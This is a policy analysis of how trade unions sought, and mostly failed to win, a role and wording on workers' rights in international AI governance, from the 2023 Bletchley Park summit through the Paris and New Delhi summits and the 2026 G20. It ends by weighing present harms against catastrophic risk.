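An administration that opposes new regulation might have produced the same objectives even with union leaders present, so the L20's exclusion may not explain the missing language.

In the statement that accompanied the objectives, G20 ministers (2026) said that governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and limit new regulation to issues those rules cannot address. A host that promotes this approach is unlikely to propose a new duty to bargain over software. Even under more favourable conditions, access has not got unions the wording they wanted. OECD ministers left social dialogue out of their 2024 statement after consulting TUAC, and South Africa's AI task force ignored workers although the presidency recognised the L20.

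The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) indicates that other governments accepted the text, rather than the United States issuing its own summary. Brazil's labour minister had taken part in the L20's event earlier in the year, yet the final objectives contain nothing on social dialogue. Either no government pressed for its inclusion, or those that did gave way.

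However, the first Trump administration joined the consensus on the OECD and G20 AI Principles in 2019, including the phrase on social dialogue. A government that dislikes regulation can therefore still accept such mild language. The circumstances differed in 2019, when Japan was chairing the G20 and ministers were adapting a text that the OECD had already agreed. Still, the precedent makes it plausible that unions or a labour ministry could have secured a reference to social dialogue in 2026, though a commitment to bargaining was probably out of reach.

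The decision not to convene an employment working group may have mattered more than the refusal to recognise the L20. With a working group, labour ministries could have negotiated a separate text on AI at work, and unions could have lobbied them at home. India's presidency is a rough comparison. International unions said that the government had sidelined them, but labour ministers still met and produced an outcome document, and the leaders wrote about platform workers. Labour ministers had no equivalent meeting in 2026. Several trade ministers did issue a joint statement against forced labour in supply chains, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Trade Ministerial Outcomes on Food Security* (2026), but technology ministries wrote the text on AI and jobs.

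The United States excluded the L20 and dropped the working group at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome how much each decision mattered. The same problem will arise if Britain reverses both during its presidency. A draft of the Chapel Hill objectives would be more informative, especially if it showed that the host had removed a line on social dialogue that a government had proposed.

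### The Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) cites local experts who say AI may be a major topic. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), published in July, cites sources who said the United States had removed much of the substance from the G20's programme and saw the summit mainly as a setting for talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

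As of 5 December, the leaders had not published a declaration. The sherpas were to meet for the last time on 10–12 December to resolve remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). Unions could still ask their governments' sherpas to add a reference to social dialogue, but they had no official channel to the host.

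## Unions at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits

The British government's attendance list for the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, includes no trade unions. Two days before the summit opened, the TUC, the AFL-CIO and the ITUC joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter of protest to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The declaration that governments then agreed covers some of the harms the signatories had raised, such as bias, but does not mention workers or unions.

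### The guest list

The government wanted a "small and focused discussion" and limited the summit to around 100 participants, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, explained the choice of guests on social media about a month beforehand. He expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported. The only companies attending would be those "building the most powerful models". Clifford said this was a way to scrutinise businesses whose systems might be dangerous, not to protect them from competition.

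The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 attending organisations and governments besides the host, more than that plan implied.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, RAND Corporation |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Palantir, Sony, techUK |
| Other governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
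| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe |
| Trade unions | 0 | None |

Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Several of the 40, including Sony and Salesforce, were not known for building the most powerful models, so the government didn't apply Clifford's criterion strictly. The list also includes techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, so businesses had a membership organisation at the summit while workers did not. The OECD attended but TUAC did not, and the ILO was not among the seven multilateral organisations.

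About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). One more guest from the TUC would hardly have made a difference, so lack of space is a weak explanation for the absence of unions. Other groups were left out too. In a Commons debate a week after the summit, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), no MP asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, about unions. But Scottish National Party MPs complained that the government had kept the devolved administrations away, and a Labour MP, Kevin Brennan, asked why it had excluded the creative industries. Donelan told Brennan that at a two-day meeting on frontier AI "not everybody could be engaged and attend".

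It is unclear whether the government considered inviting a union. Asked in a parliamentary question later that month for both the invitation and attendance lists, the minister, Saqib Bhatti, referred only to the published list of organisations that had attended, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

### An agenda without work

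The summit dealt mainly with misuse and loss of control. The UK government acknowledged wider risks, including discrimination and "the potential for mass automation", but said these were best dealt with through existing international processes and each country's own policies. Its examples included the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UK's white paper on AI regulation.

This division of labour made some sense for unions, because they already had seats in the OECD's expert groups and a two-day summit could not cover everything. But the OECD produces soft law, and the white paper proposed principles for existing regulators rather than a new employment law. Bletchley Park was where governments met the companies that build frontier models and agreed with them on testing.

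On the first day, guests split into eight roundtables. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances in capability and loss of control. A fourth dealt with harm to society, such as election disruption and inequality, and the other four discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not mention workers or unions. The notes on loss of control raise the possibility of a pause in some frontier AI development. Those on society recommend involving a wide range of citizens, who could include workers, for example on government advisory boards.

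Unions might have had more influence in the weeks before the summit, when the government and its partners held 24 events. The summary of these events in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names partners including techUK, the Royal Society and the British Standards Institution, but no union. One sentence in the summary reports concern, especially in the creative industries, that AI could affect jobs even if companies deploy it safely.

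### The request for a seat

Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the TUC until the end of 2022, asked the government in a written question whether it would invite a TUC representative to the summit. She also asked whether the summit would address hiring and firing by AI, intrusive surveillance and discrimination.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, answered on 26 October, six days before the summit. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), he said that the summit "is not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", but that the government took these issues "extremely seriously". He thanked union representatives for their analysis and looked forward to more engagement "after the Summit". He did not say whether the TUC would be invited. His answer shows that unions had some contact with the government before the summit, separate from the event itself.

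The open letter followed on 30 October. The TUC coordinated it with two British campaign groups: Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the Open Data Institute and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

The ITUC, the AFL-CIO, UNI Global Union and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed the letter, according to the TUC. IndustriALL also signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists British signatories including Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Union of Journalists and United Tech and Allied Workers. It gives membership figures of 191 million for the ITUC, 45 million for the ETUC and 12.5 million for the AFL-CIO. Adding these figures together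 would exaggerate the letter's support, because the AFL-CIO and most of the ETUC's large affiliates also belong to the ITUC.

The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" and a "closed door event", and objected that it put speculation about remote risks ahead of harm already happening. They wanted the communities most exposed to that harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law, a number of seats or a change to the declaration. The letter refers to workers but not to trade unions or collective bargaining, probably because such a varied coalition could agree more easily on a general demand for inclusion.

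Individual unions were blunter. *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), by the retail union Usdaw, presented the letter as a call for workers' representation. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union called the exclusion of workers "shameful" and said they needed to be "at the table from day one". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape AI.

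### How the government answered

The *Financial Times* was the first to report on the letter. The organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), records 49 appearances within about a week, with outlets including the Associated Press and the BBC's evening news, though not every item was mainly about the letter. Connected by Data wrote in its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) that it was pleased to see the letter's arguments across so much of the summit coverage.

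That publicity came too late to change much at Bletchley Park. The government published its attendee list the day after the letter came out, and countries agreed the declaration the day after that. The list included two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, wrote in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) that some civil society groups had received invitations after wide concern about the narrow guest list. Complaints may therefore have helped some campaigners, but not unions, to get invitations.

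Ministers defended the choice of subject but made no concession on union representation. In a speech four days before the letter, Sunak had said that people did not need to "be losing sleep over right now" the existential risk from AI, but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit should concentrate on it. After the summit, he described AI as "a co-pilot" that helps people work faster and does not necessarily replace them. Donelan told MPs that 60% of today's jobs had not existed in 1940 and that AI would create new ones. Neither remark about jobs dealt with who decides how an employer uses AI, which was the unions' main concern.

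### The letter and the Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Its first paragraphs acknowledge risks from AI systems already in use, and some of the wording corresponds to that of the letter.

| In the open letter | Closest wording in the declaration |
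|---|---|
| Dismissal by algorithm | AI is in use in "employment", among other areas, and poses "significant risks" there |
| Unfair profiling of people who apply for loans | "Fairness" and "bias mitigation" |
| Biometric surveillance and predictive policing | "Privacy and data protection"; human rights |
| A few large companies gaining power and squeezing out small businesses and artists | None |
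| An equal seat for the people most exposed to harm | Involving "a broad range of partners as appropriate" |

Governments described the present harms as "critically important" and said addressing them was urgent. But the commitments at the end of the declaration were to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks and develop policies to manage them. On harm from everyday uses of AI, governments mainly welcomed work going on elsewhere.

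The declaration lists governments, companies, civil society and academia as the groups that need to cooperate on safety. Unions would have to count themselves as civil society, a label that does not reflect their role as negotiators with employers. The declaration also does not mention social dialogue, although 16 of the 28 countries were OECD members and had accepted that phrase in the OECD AI Principles four years earlier. It does mention health, education, food security and biodiversity, which weakens any argument by the British government that a short text on frontier AI did not need to repeat the Principles.

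The chair's summary is closer to the signatories' position. It records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as risks at the frontier. However, unions fail the access step of the three-step test of influence, and there are other explanations for the wording. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, attended the summit. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, also urged attention to near-term risks in a speech in London that week. The letter may have helped to make the subject harder to avoid, but there is no evidence that governments changed any wording because of it.

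Some of the summit's other results were more lasting than its declaration. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began work on an international scientific report. The participating countries would have representatives on the report's advisory panel. Unions had no part in the talks that produced these arrangements, and none of the arrangements reserved a place for them. In February 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, was still asking the government what consultation with unions the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, was carrying out, according to Hansard's *AI* (2026).

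### Unions outside the summit

During the summit, unions made their case at the AI Fringe, a week of public events in London and elsewhere. At a conference on work held by the Institute for the Future of Work and Warwick Business School, a Communication Workers Union representative said AI was pushing postal workers to make more deliveries per shift for no extra pay. A voice artist said companies had trained AI on recordings from casting sessions without consent or proper compensation. Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to the Fringe as a People's Panel on AI, which produced seven recommendations.

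Unions also pointed to the United States. Davenport reported in *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union* that American unions had taken part in an AI summit held by the Biden administration. Pakes, Prospect's deputy general secretary, told her that the British government was deliberately overlooking work. He also called himself a "tech optimist" and said that Britain could not prosper without adapting.

The TUC's main project was its own AI and Employment Bill. In September 2023 it had set up a taskforce of specialists in law, technology, politics, human resources and the voluntary sector to draft it. Mary Towers, the TUC policy officer leading its work on AI, said in an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering that the bill would cover consultation with workers, equality, transparency, explanations of decisions and a right to deal with a person. Workers would also have the same rights over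 their data as their employer, so that they could pool it and use it collectively.

Towers also proposed using collective agreements. An agreement could set up a committee to give staff a say in buying, developing and using AI, and require the employer to hire an expert to assist the committee. It could also give workers the right to try out a system and to reject certain uses. She cited the Writers Guild of America's recent agreement, which gave screenwriters some control over AI in their industry. These proposals are much more concrete than the open letter's call for a seat at the table.

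The government had said before the summit that it would deal with wider risks through its white paper. In February 2024, it responded to the consultation on that paper and proposed no new law on AI at work. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the TUC, accused it of "ducking this issue". The TUC published its bill that April, but a union cannot introduce a bill in Parliament. After the general election in July, it was up to a Labour government to decide whether to legislate.

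Labour has given unions more access than Sunak did. When asked whether unions had been consulted on the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, the minister, Feryal Clark, said ministers had "recently met" the TUC's assistant general secretary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She answered a month after the plan came out and did not make clear whether the meeting took place in time to affect it. In another written answer in the same source, the government says it "routinely" brings unions together with companies and academics to discuss AI and the labour market.

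Prospect, which had protested about exclusion in 2023, has since gained a leading role in a government scheme. Its general secretary, Mike Clancy, was chosen to co-chair the Early Careers Alliance, a partnership of government, industry and unions to help young people into work, according to the *Morning Star*'s *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*. But the £20 million package concerns entry-level jobs, not the rights in the TUC's bill, and the TUC called the government's announcements "tentative first steps". When peers raised AI's effect on jobs in February 2026, the minister gave a similar answer, citing training for 10 million workers and better evidence from a new Future of Work Unit.

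### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. In Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Bhatti told MPs that the summit built on the legacy of Bletchley Park. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which added innovation and inclusiveness to the original theme of safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models.

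It is unclear what part unions played at the Seoul summit. Korea's two national union centres, the FKTU and the KCTU, both belong to the ITUC, which had signed the Bletchley letter, but it is uncertain whether either sought or received an invitation. Seoul therefore cannot be taken as evidence that unions were excluded again, or that the letter had worked.

Before Bletchley, Towers had hoped governments would at least commit to including a wider range of people at later summits. They agreed to involve "a broad range of partners as appropriate", which left the hosts in Seoul free to decide whether that included unions.

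## Unions at the Paris and New Delhi summits

A union leader spoke on the main stage of the third AI summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. No union had been on the attendance list for the Bletchley Park summit fifteen months earlier. But the statement that governments issued in Paris contains little about work, and the strongest language on bargaining is in a separate, voluntary pledge for companies. In New Delhi a year later, governments endorsed a declaration that covers workers' skills but not their rights.

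### How France brought unions in

The French organisers made the future of work an official theme and appointed an envoy for it, Sana de Courcelles. Almost 40 representatives of governments, international union and employer bodies, universities and business contributed to the preparations. On the first day de Courcelles moderated a panel with Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, ILO head Gilbert Houngbo, and the chief executives of Airbus and the staffing company Adecco. According to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), Hoffman said workers did not trust employers to "include them in decisions about how and where AI will be used". Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, also presented at the summit for African Tech Workers Rising, a project that UNI backs. Even so, UNI described Hoffman as one of the few participants who spoke directly for workers.

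Unions had more speakers at a conference that the labour ministry held the same day. The French Ministry of Labour's programme, *L’IA & le monde du travail* (2025), listed Eric Manzi, the ITUC's deputy general secretary, on a panel with the French labour minister, the head of the IOE and Houngbo. Later in the afternoon, the ETUC and five French union confederations shared a session with employers' organisations. The ministry had scheduled 14 speakers for those 80 minutes, which left little time for each.

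Manzi said that AI would change work whatever happened, and that the question was "how it is managed". In a statement reproduced in Scoop's *AI Action Summit*, the ITUC asked for union involvement in decisions about introducing AI, human oversight of decisions on jobs and pay, and a binding ILO convention on platform work.

Two advisory bodies in which unions sit alongside employers and other groups also contributed. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) adopted an opinion on AI in January by 99 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. CESE's *Pour une IA au service de l'intérêt général* (2025) presents it as civil society's contribution to the summit. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) took part in a summit workshop with union leaders and chief executives. It had recently adopted an opinion in favour of "pro-worker AI", which called for rules to fill gaps in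 the protection of workers' rights. A member of the employers' group presented a counter-opinion, attached to the main one, arguing that the EU already had the laws it needed. Both sides supported human control over AI but disagreed about whether to legislate.

This was a large improvement on Bletchley Park, but French unions disagreed about how significant it was. In a written contribution requested by the organisers, the CGT (2025), one of France's two largest confederations, strongly regretted that nobody had formally asked unions to help build the summit, including its work on employment, outside an existing government committee on international social dialogue. It said the same of the ETUC and the ITUC. The ETUC wrote to President Emmanuel Macron on the opening day. Davies reports in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit* that it asked governments to regulate AI in the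 workplace, enforce competition law against large technology companies, including by breaking them up, and give unions better representation at future summits.

### What the Paris statement says about work

The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities. The fourth is "encouraging AI deployment that positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". To support this, governments recognised a need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories. They also aimed to use AI to "foster productivity, skill development, quality and working conditions and social dialogue".

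The last phrase gives unions less than it appears to, because it presents AI as a tool for fostering social dialogue. The OECD AI Principles present social dialogue as a means of managing the transition to AI. A government could follow the Paris wording by funding an app for works council meetings, without giving workers any say over the software their employer buys. The statement does not mention unions or collective bargaining. Its opening list of participants includes civil society, business and researchers but no workers' organisations, although Hoffman had just spoken on the main stage.

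On the three-step test of influence, unions clearly had access, and one phrase roughly matches what they wanted. It is hard to credit them with the rest. The observatories look like a project of labour ministries, since Germany and France already had such bodies and presented them at the ministry's conference. The CGT had argued in its contribution that international action on work had to go beyond observatories, company commitments and non-binding charters, but these are roughly what the summit then produced on the subject.

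The ETUC's letter is an even clearer case of similar wording without influence. In it, the ETUC complained about the dominance of a few technology companies, and the summit statement lists "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities. But the letter went to Macron on the first day of the summit, far too late to influence the statement that governments issued on the second. The statement's phrase on social dialogue could have come from unions through the preparatory work, from the French government or from the OECD's existing language. Without a draft of the statement, it is impossible to tell which.

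The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the summit text, but the United States and Britain did not. In his summit speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Neither objection was about work, and Vance promised that his government's approach to AI would be pro-worker. British officials took part in the labour ministry's conference and later in the work of the observatories.

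### The pledge that employers signed

According to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), more than 70 employers signed a document that offers unions much more, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). Its six headings are social dialogue, investment in skills, health and safety, non-discrimination, privacy, and sharing the benefits with business partners and their workers.

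| Subject | What signatories promise | What the pledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | To promote social dialogue over adopting, deploying and assessing AI, "including through collective bargaining" | Whether a company needs an agreement before it installs a system |
| Training | To invest in skills and support retraining, in collaboration with unions and employers' organisations | How much to spend, and on whom |
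| AI supply chain | To require AI providers to respect global labour standards for data workers, including living wages | How to check, and what to do about a provider that refuses |
| Surveillance | To protect workers from the misuse of digital monitoring | What counts as misuse |
| Audits | To involve "stakeholders" in monitoring AI's effects | Whether unions are among them |

The pledge goes further than the L7 and B7's 2024 joint statement, which left out bargaining over the introduction of AI and protection for data labellers. In Paris, individual companies accepted language on both. This suggests that employers' associations, which need a position most of their members can accept, are more cautious than their most willing members.

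Part of the pledge can also be traced to unions, which is rare for an international text on AI. In their joint statement, L7 and B7 asked for the benefits of AI to be "fairly redistributed amongst workers and across the value chain". The preamble of the pledge cites the statement by name and repeats this point almost word for word. However, the unions wrote the statement jointly with business groups, and the preamble contains no commitments. The clause on data workers could plausibly have come from UNI, which had been campaigning on the subject, but also from the ILO or the G7 labour ministers, who in September 2024 had called for these workers to be protected.

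Most of the commitments begin with verbs such as "promote", "support" and "foster". A company with a strong union could fulfil the promise on bargaining by negotiating an agreement on AI, but companies without a union could also sign it, despite having nobody to bargain with. The supply-chain clause is firmer because it includes a "requirement" on AI providers, which a large customer could write into its contracts. Smaller customers would have little leverage over a provider such as Microsoft or Google.

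Hoffman praised the first signatories but called the pledge "not a replacement for regulation, but a complement". She wanted them to act on their promises in the "days and weeks" after the summit.

A union that wants to hold its employer to the pledge must first find out whether the employer signed. The ministry's text ends with the heading "List of first signatories", followed only by a note that company and organisation logos should go there. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* lists KPMG as a supporter and counts 29 signatories among the members of Impact AI, a French business network. This is well under half of UNI's total. These sources also don't make clear whether any leading AI developer signed, which matters because developers are major customers for data labelling.

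### Who checks the pledge

Under the pledge, companies committed to measuring their own progress, and no outside body monitors the signatories. An international working group would propose "a limited list of indicators" by September 2025, and the companies' self-assessments "can be consolidated" into a collective result for the 2026 G7 summit in France. The plan has no provision for unions to verify companies' reports or for removing a company that does nothing.

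Even the indicators seem to have been slow to arrive. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a report from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, compares the six commitments with measures that companies already publish for investors. Some match, such as those on training and workplace safety, but the report identifies critical gaps in measuring the risks of AI itself. It proposes a forum, run by France and Canada, to develop voluntary indicators for the pledge, which suggests that the working group had not yet produced a set that companies were using.

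On 11 February 2026 the French government held a conference to mark a year since the summit. The programme, Ministères sociaux's *L’IA & le monde du travail* (2026), includes an hour on responsible AI in companies, with speakers from Impact AI, Schneider Electric and the energy company EDF. It does not name the pledge, though speakers may have discussed it. The unions got a better slot than in 2025, with ten speakers in two hours, including Evelyn Astor of the ITUC, Ben Richards of UNI and the same five French confederations.

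One of those confederations, Force Ouvrière, was impatient and headed its statement the next day "enfin des actes ?" ("action at last?"). In *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, it said it had spoken alongside the ITUC and the ETUC in favour of concrete measures for workers.

G7 labour ministers met the L7 and B7 in Geneva in June 2026, under France's presidency. In their communiqué, published on 10 June (G7, 2026), the ministers promised an online hub on AI training, to be hosted by the OECD, and referred back to the G7's own action plan on AI at work. They mentioned neither the pledge nor any self-assessments, although the communiqué would have been a natural place to report what the signatories had done. They also did not mention an OECD Recommendation on AI in the labour market, which was due for adoption in 2025 according to the pledge.

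Individual companies may have changed their practice without publicising it, but the starting point in France was low. Nine months after the Paris summit, the national agency for working conditions (Anact) described dialogue between employers and staff about technology as "balbutiant" (still in its infancy) in *Le développement du dialogue social technologique en France* (2025).

The network of observatories has produced more in its first year. At the anniversary conference, officials or researchers from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France were due to present their findings. A related network of research labs, which also dates from the summit, published its first annual report the day before. *AI@Work Labs* (2026) describes an effort to study how people experience and negotiate AI in real workplaces, as a complement to economic models. Better evidence of this kind could help unions,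 particularly because the OECD surveys can establish little about consultation. But governments can commission such research without deciding anything about workers' rights.

### The counter-summit

On the afternoon that Hoffman spoke, other trade unionists denounced the summit at a "counter-summit" in the Théâtre de la Concorde, less than a kilometre away. The philosopher Éric Sadin devised the event and organised it with the SNJ, a journalists' union. The Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of 19 groups of writers, translators, illustrators and other artists, backed it. In its statement, the alliance accused the official summit of promoting AI without critical thought and condemned the "pillage" of creative work.

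Speakers concentrated on AI already in use. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) quoted Sandrine Larizza, of the CGT at the French public employment service, who said generative AI had begun to answer job seekers' emails in place of staff. She thought it made people work faster but respond less to users' needs. Marie Vairon, of the postal union Sud PTT, said the post office was testing about 40 AI projects with postal workers. A scheduling tool in general use since 2023 had produced results she called "not conclusive", and a chatbot at the post office's bank handled some 300,000 calls a month.

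Not everyone there rejected the technology. Stéphanie de Vanssay, of the union federation UNSA, said that students were using AI "whether we like it or not" and that schools urgently needed to explain how and why to use it.

A coalition called Hiatus took a harder line. Its members intend to resist the "massive and widespread deployment" of AI, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025). The signatories of Hiatus's manifesto, *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025), include a national secretary of the union federation Solidaires and the general secretary of SNES-FSU, which represents secondary school teachers.

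The split partly reflects who was invited. The labour ministry's programme lists the five confederations that French law recognises as representative at national level. Solidaires, UNSA and the FSU are not among them, so they had less to lose by attacking the summit from outside.

This does not explain the CGT, which took part in both events. Agathe Le Berder, from its union for engineers and managers, was on the ministry's programme, while Larizza spoke at the theatre and the CGT's union for visual artists signed the artists' statement. A confederation has to deal with governments on behalf of all its members, while its branches speak for people in particular jobs. These roles can lead to different tactics even when people agree on most of the substance. In its contribution to the official summit, the CGT had demanded a union right to veto an employer's AI strategy and an ILO convention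 on AI. Its *Appel à une régulation démocratique de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release from the summit's second day, called for a similar convention, an EU directive and protection from surveillance by algorithm.

The official summit also offered some workers less than others. A bank clerk could benefit if her employer signed the pledge and negotiated over a chatbot. But many translators and illustrators are self-employed, so a promise by employers to bargain with their own staff does not help them. Their complaint is often against a technology company that trained a model on their work. They most wanted to discuss whether AI should spread, which the summit took for granted.

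### New Delhi and the declaration on skills

India hosted the fourth summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026). The OECD published its guidance for companies that week and also announced an index to track how well governments are implementing the OECD AI Principles (OECD, 2026). If the index measures action on the labour market principle, unions could use it to compare governments.

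The New Delhi programme covered work mainly as a question of jobs and training. In a session on "data for labour market resilience" on the second day, participants discussed early signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs with high exposure to AI, according to NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026), an Indian government summary. The summary names no speakers, so it does not show whether a union took part. It is also unclear who represented labour at the summit as a whole. India's record on labour representation is mixed, given the dispute over the BMS's role in the L20 in 2023.

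Other groups also had trouble being heard. Amnesty International, which had signed the open letter before Bletchley Park, wrote in *India’s AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026) that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start". The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights and technology, was more positive. It had helped to bring nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders to Delhi, and it wrote in *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that participants had become more diverse. However, it was describing its own events, and neither organisation was speaking for unions.

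The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, covers work under the heading "Human Capital". It calls for AI literacy, better vocational training and "meaningful skilling and reskilling", and takes note of voluntary principles on reskilling and a "playbook" on developing the AI workforce. It does not mention unions, social dialogue, working conditions or monitoring by employers. The Paris statement did mention working conditions and social dialogue, though loosely.

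Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and Britain. It describes almost all the initiatives it mentions as voluntary, which presumably made it easier to sign. A mention of social dialogue would not necessarily have stopped the United States from endorsing it, given what the country accepted in 2019.

A draft of the declaration is available for this summit, unlike for Paris. EU officials circulated a revised version to national delegations on 10 February, six days before the opening, and the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the same passage on human capital, word for word. The whole draft is almost identical to the final text, apart from corrections to the English and the list of countries. Anything a union said in New Delhi therefore came too late to affect the declaration.

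The draft does not show what earlier versions contained, so a government might already have removed a line on workers' rights. In Brussels, the draft went to the EU's working party on telecommunications and the information society, whose members would not usually be the officials who deal with unions. The ITUC, UNI and the ETUC spoke at the anniversary conference in Paris the following day. The ambassador to France from India, the next summit's host, was on the programme to help open the conference, but the wording on work was already final.

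### The strike over India's labour codes

On 12 February, four days before the summit opened, Indian unions held a national strike over the country's new labour codes. The four codes, which came into force in November 2025, replaced 29 national laws on wages, industrial relations, social security and safety at work. A joint platform of ten national union centres, which does not include the BMS, led the opposition to the codes.

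The unions objected that the codes make it easier to dismiss workers and harder to strike. Industrial employers with 100 or more workers used to need government permission for layoffs or closure, and the threshold is now 300. Workers throughout industry must also now give notice before striking. The government answers that the codes simplify an unwieldy set of laws and extend social security to groups that had little protection, including people who work through online platforms.

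The strikers' complaints were about employment law, so the strike should not count as a protest against the summit or as a union position on AI, even though the dates were close. Unions had been fighting the labour codes since Parliament passed them in 2019 and 2020, before the first AI summit.

The codes could still influence how AI affects Indian workers. If a factory with 200 employees automates its inspection line, its owner can now lay people off without asking the government. The training the declaration recommends might help those workers find other jobs, but would give them no say in the decision. The recognition of platform workers could help them, however, because software often assigns their work and sets their pay.

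### The next summit

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The ILO is based there, so workers' representatives and labour officials will be nearby. The ETUC asked in 2025 for better representation at future summits, but no standing arrangement followed, and the New Delhi declaration does not guarantee unions a place, so they will again need an invitation from the host. To influence the summit's text, they would also have to reach the officials drafting it well before the delegations arrive.

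## Whether present harms should come before catastrophic risk

When unions signed the open letter before the Bletchley Park summit, they objected to its subject as well as its guest list. They thought governments were paying too much attention to catastrophic risk and too little to harm that AI was already causing. The letter, which the TUC published in full, does not set out this argument step by step, but it rests on three premises:

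- **Present harms are certain and catastrophic ones speculative.** The signatories contrasted "remote" risks with harms that people feel "in the here and now".
- **Attention to one displaces the other.** They called the summit "overly focused" on existential risks.
- **The catastrophic framing helps the companies that promote it.** Frontier systems come from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

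The conclusion is that governments should put workers and present harms first. The signatories did not want governments to ignore the future, and wrote that tackling present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Mary Towers of the TUC took a milder position in her interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, one that governments could satisfy by working on both present and future risks. She said the risks of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, were "worthy of consideration and attention", as long as governments did not overlook immediate risks because of them.

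The stronger conclusion also assumes that a certain harm deserves priority over an uncertain one, even if the uncertain one would be far worse. People don't usually reason this way about fires or pandemics. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of an AI "doomsday", sums up the alternative in its title: the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive equals eight million expected deaths. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate such a probability, and by this reasoning a large enough imagined disaster could outweigh any real one. The case for giving catastrophic risk priority therefore depends heavily on how good the evidence for it is.

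### Evidence on catastrophic risk since 2023

In 2023 much of the case for worrying about loss of control was theoretical. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, said in a February 2026 interview with Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

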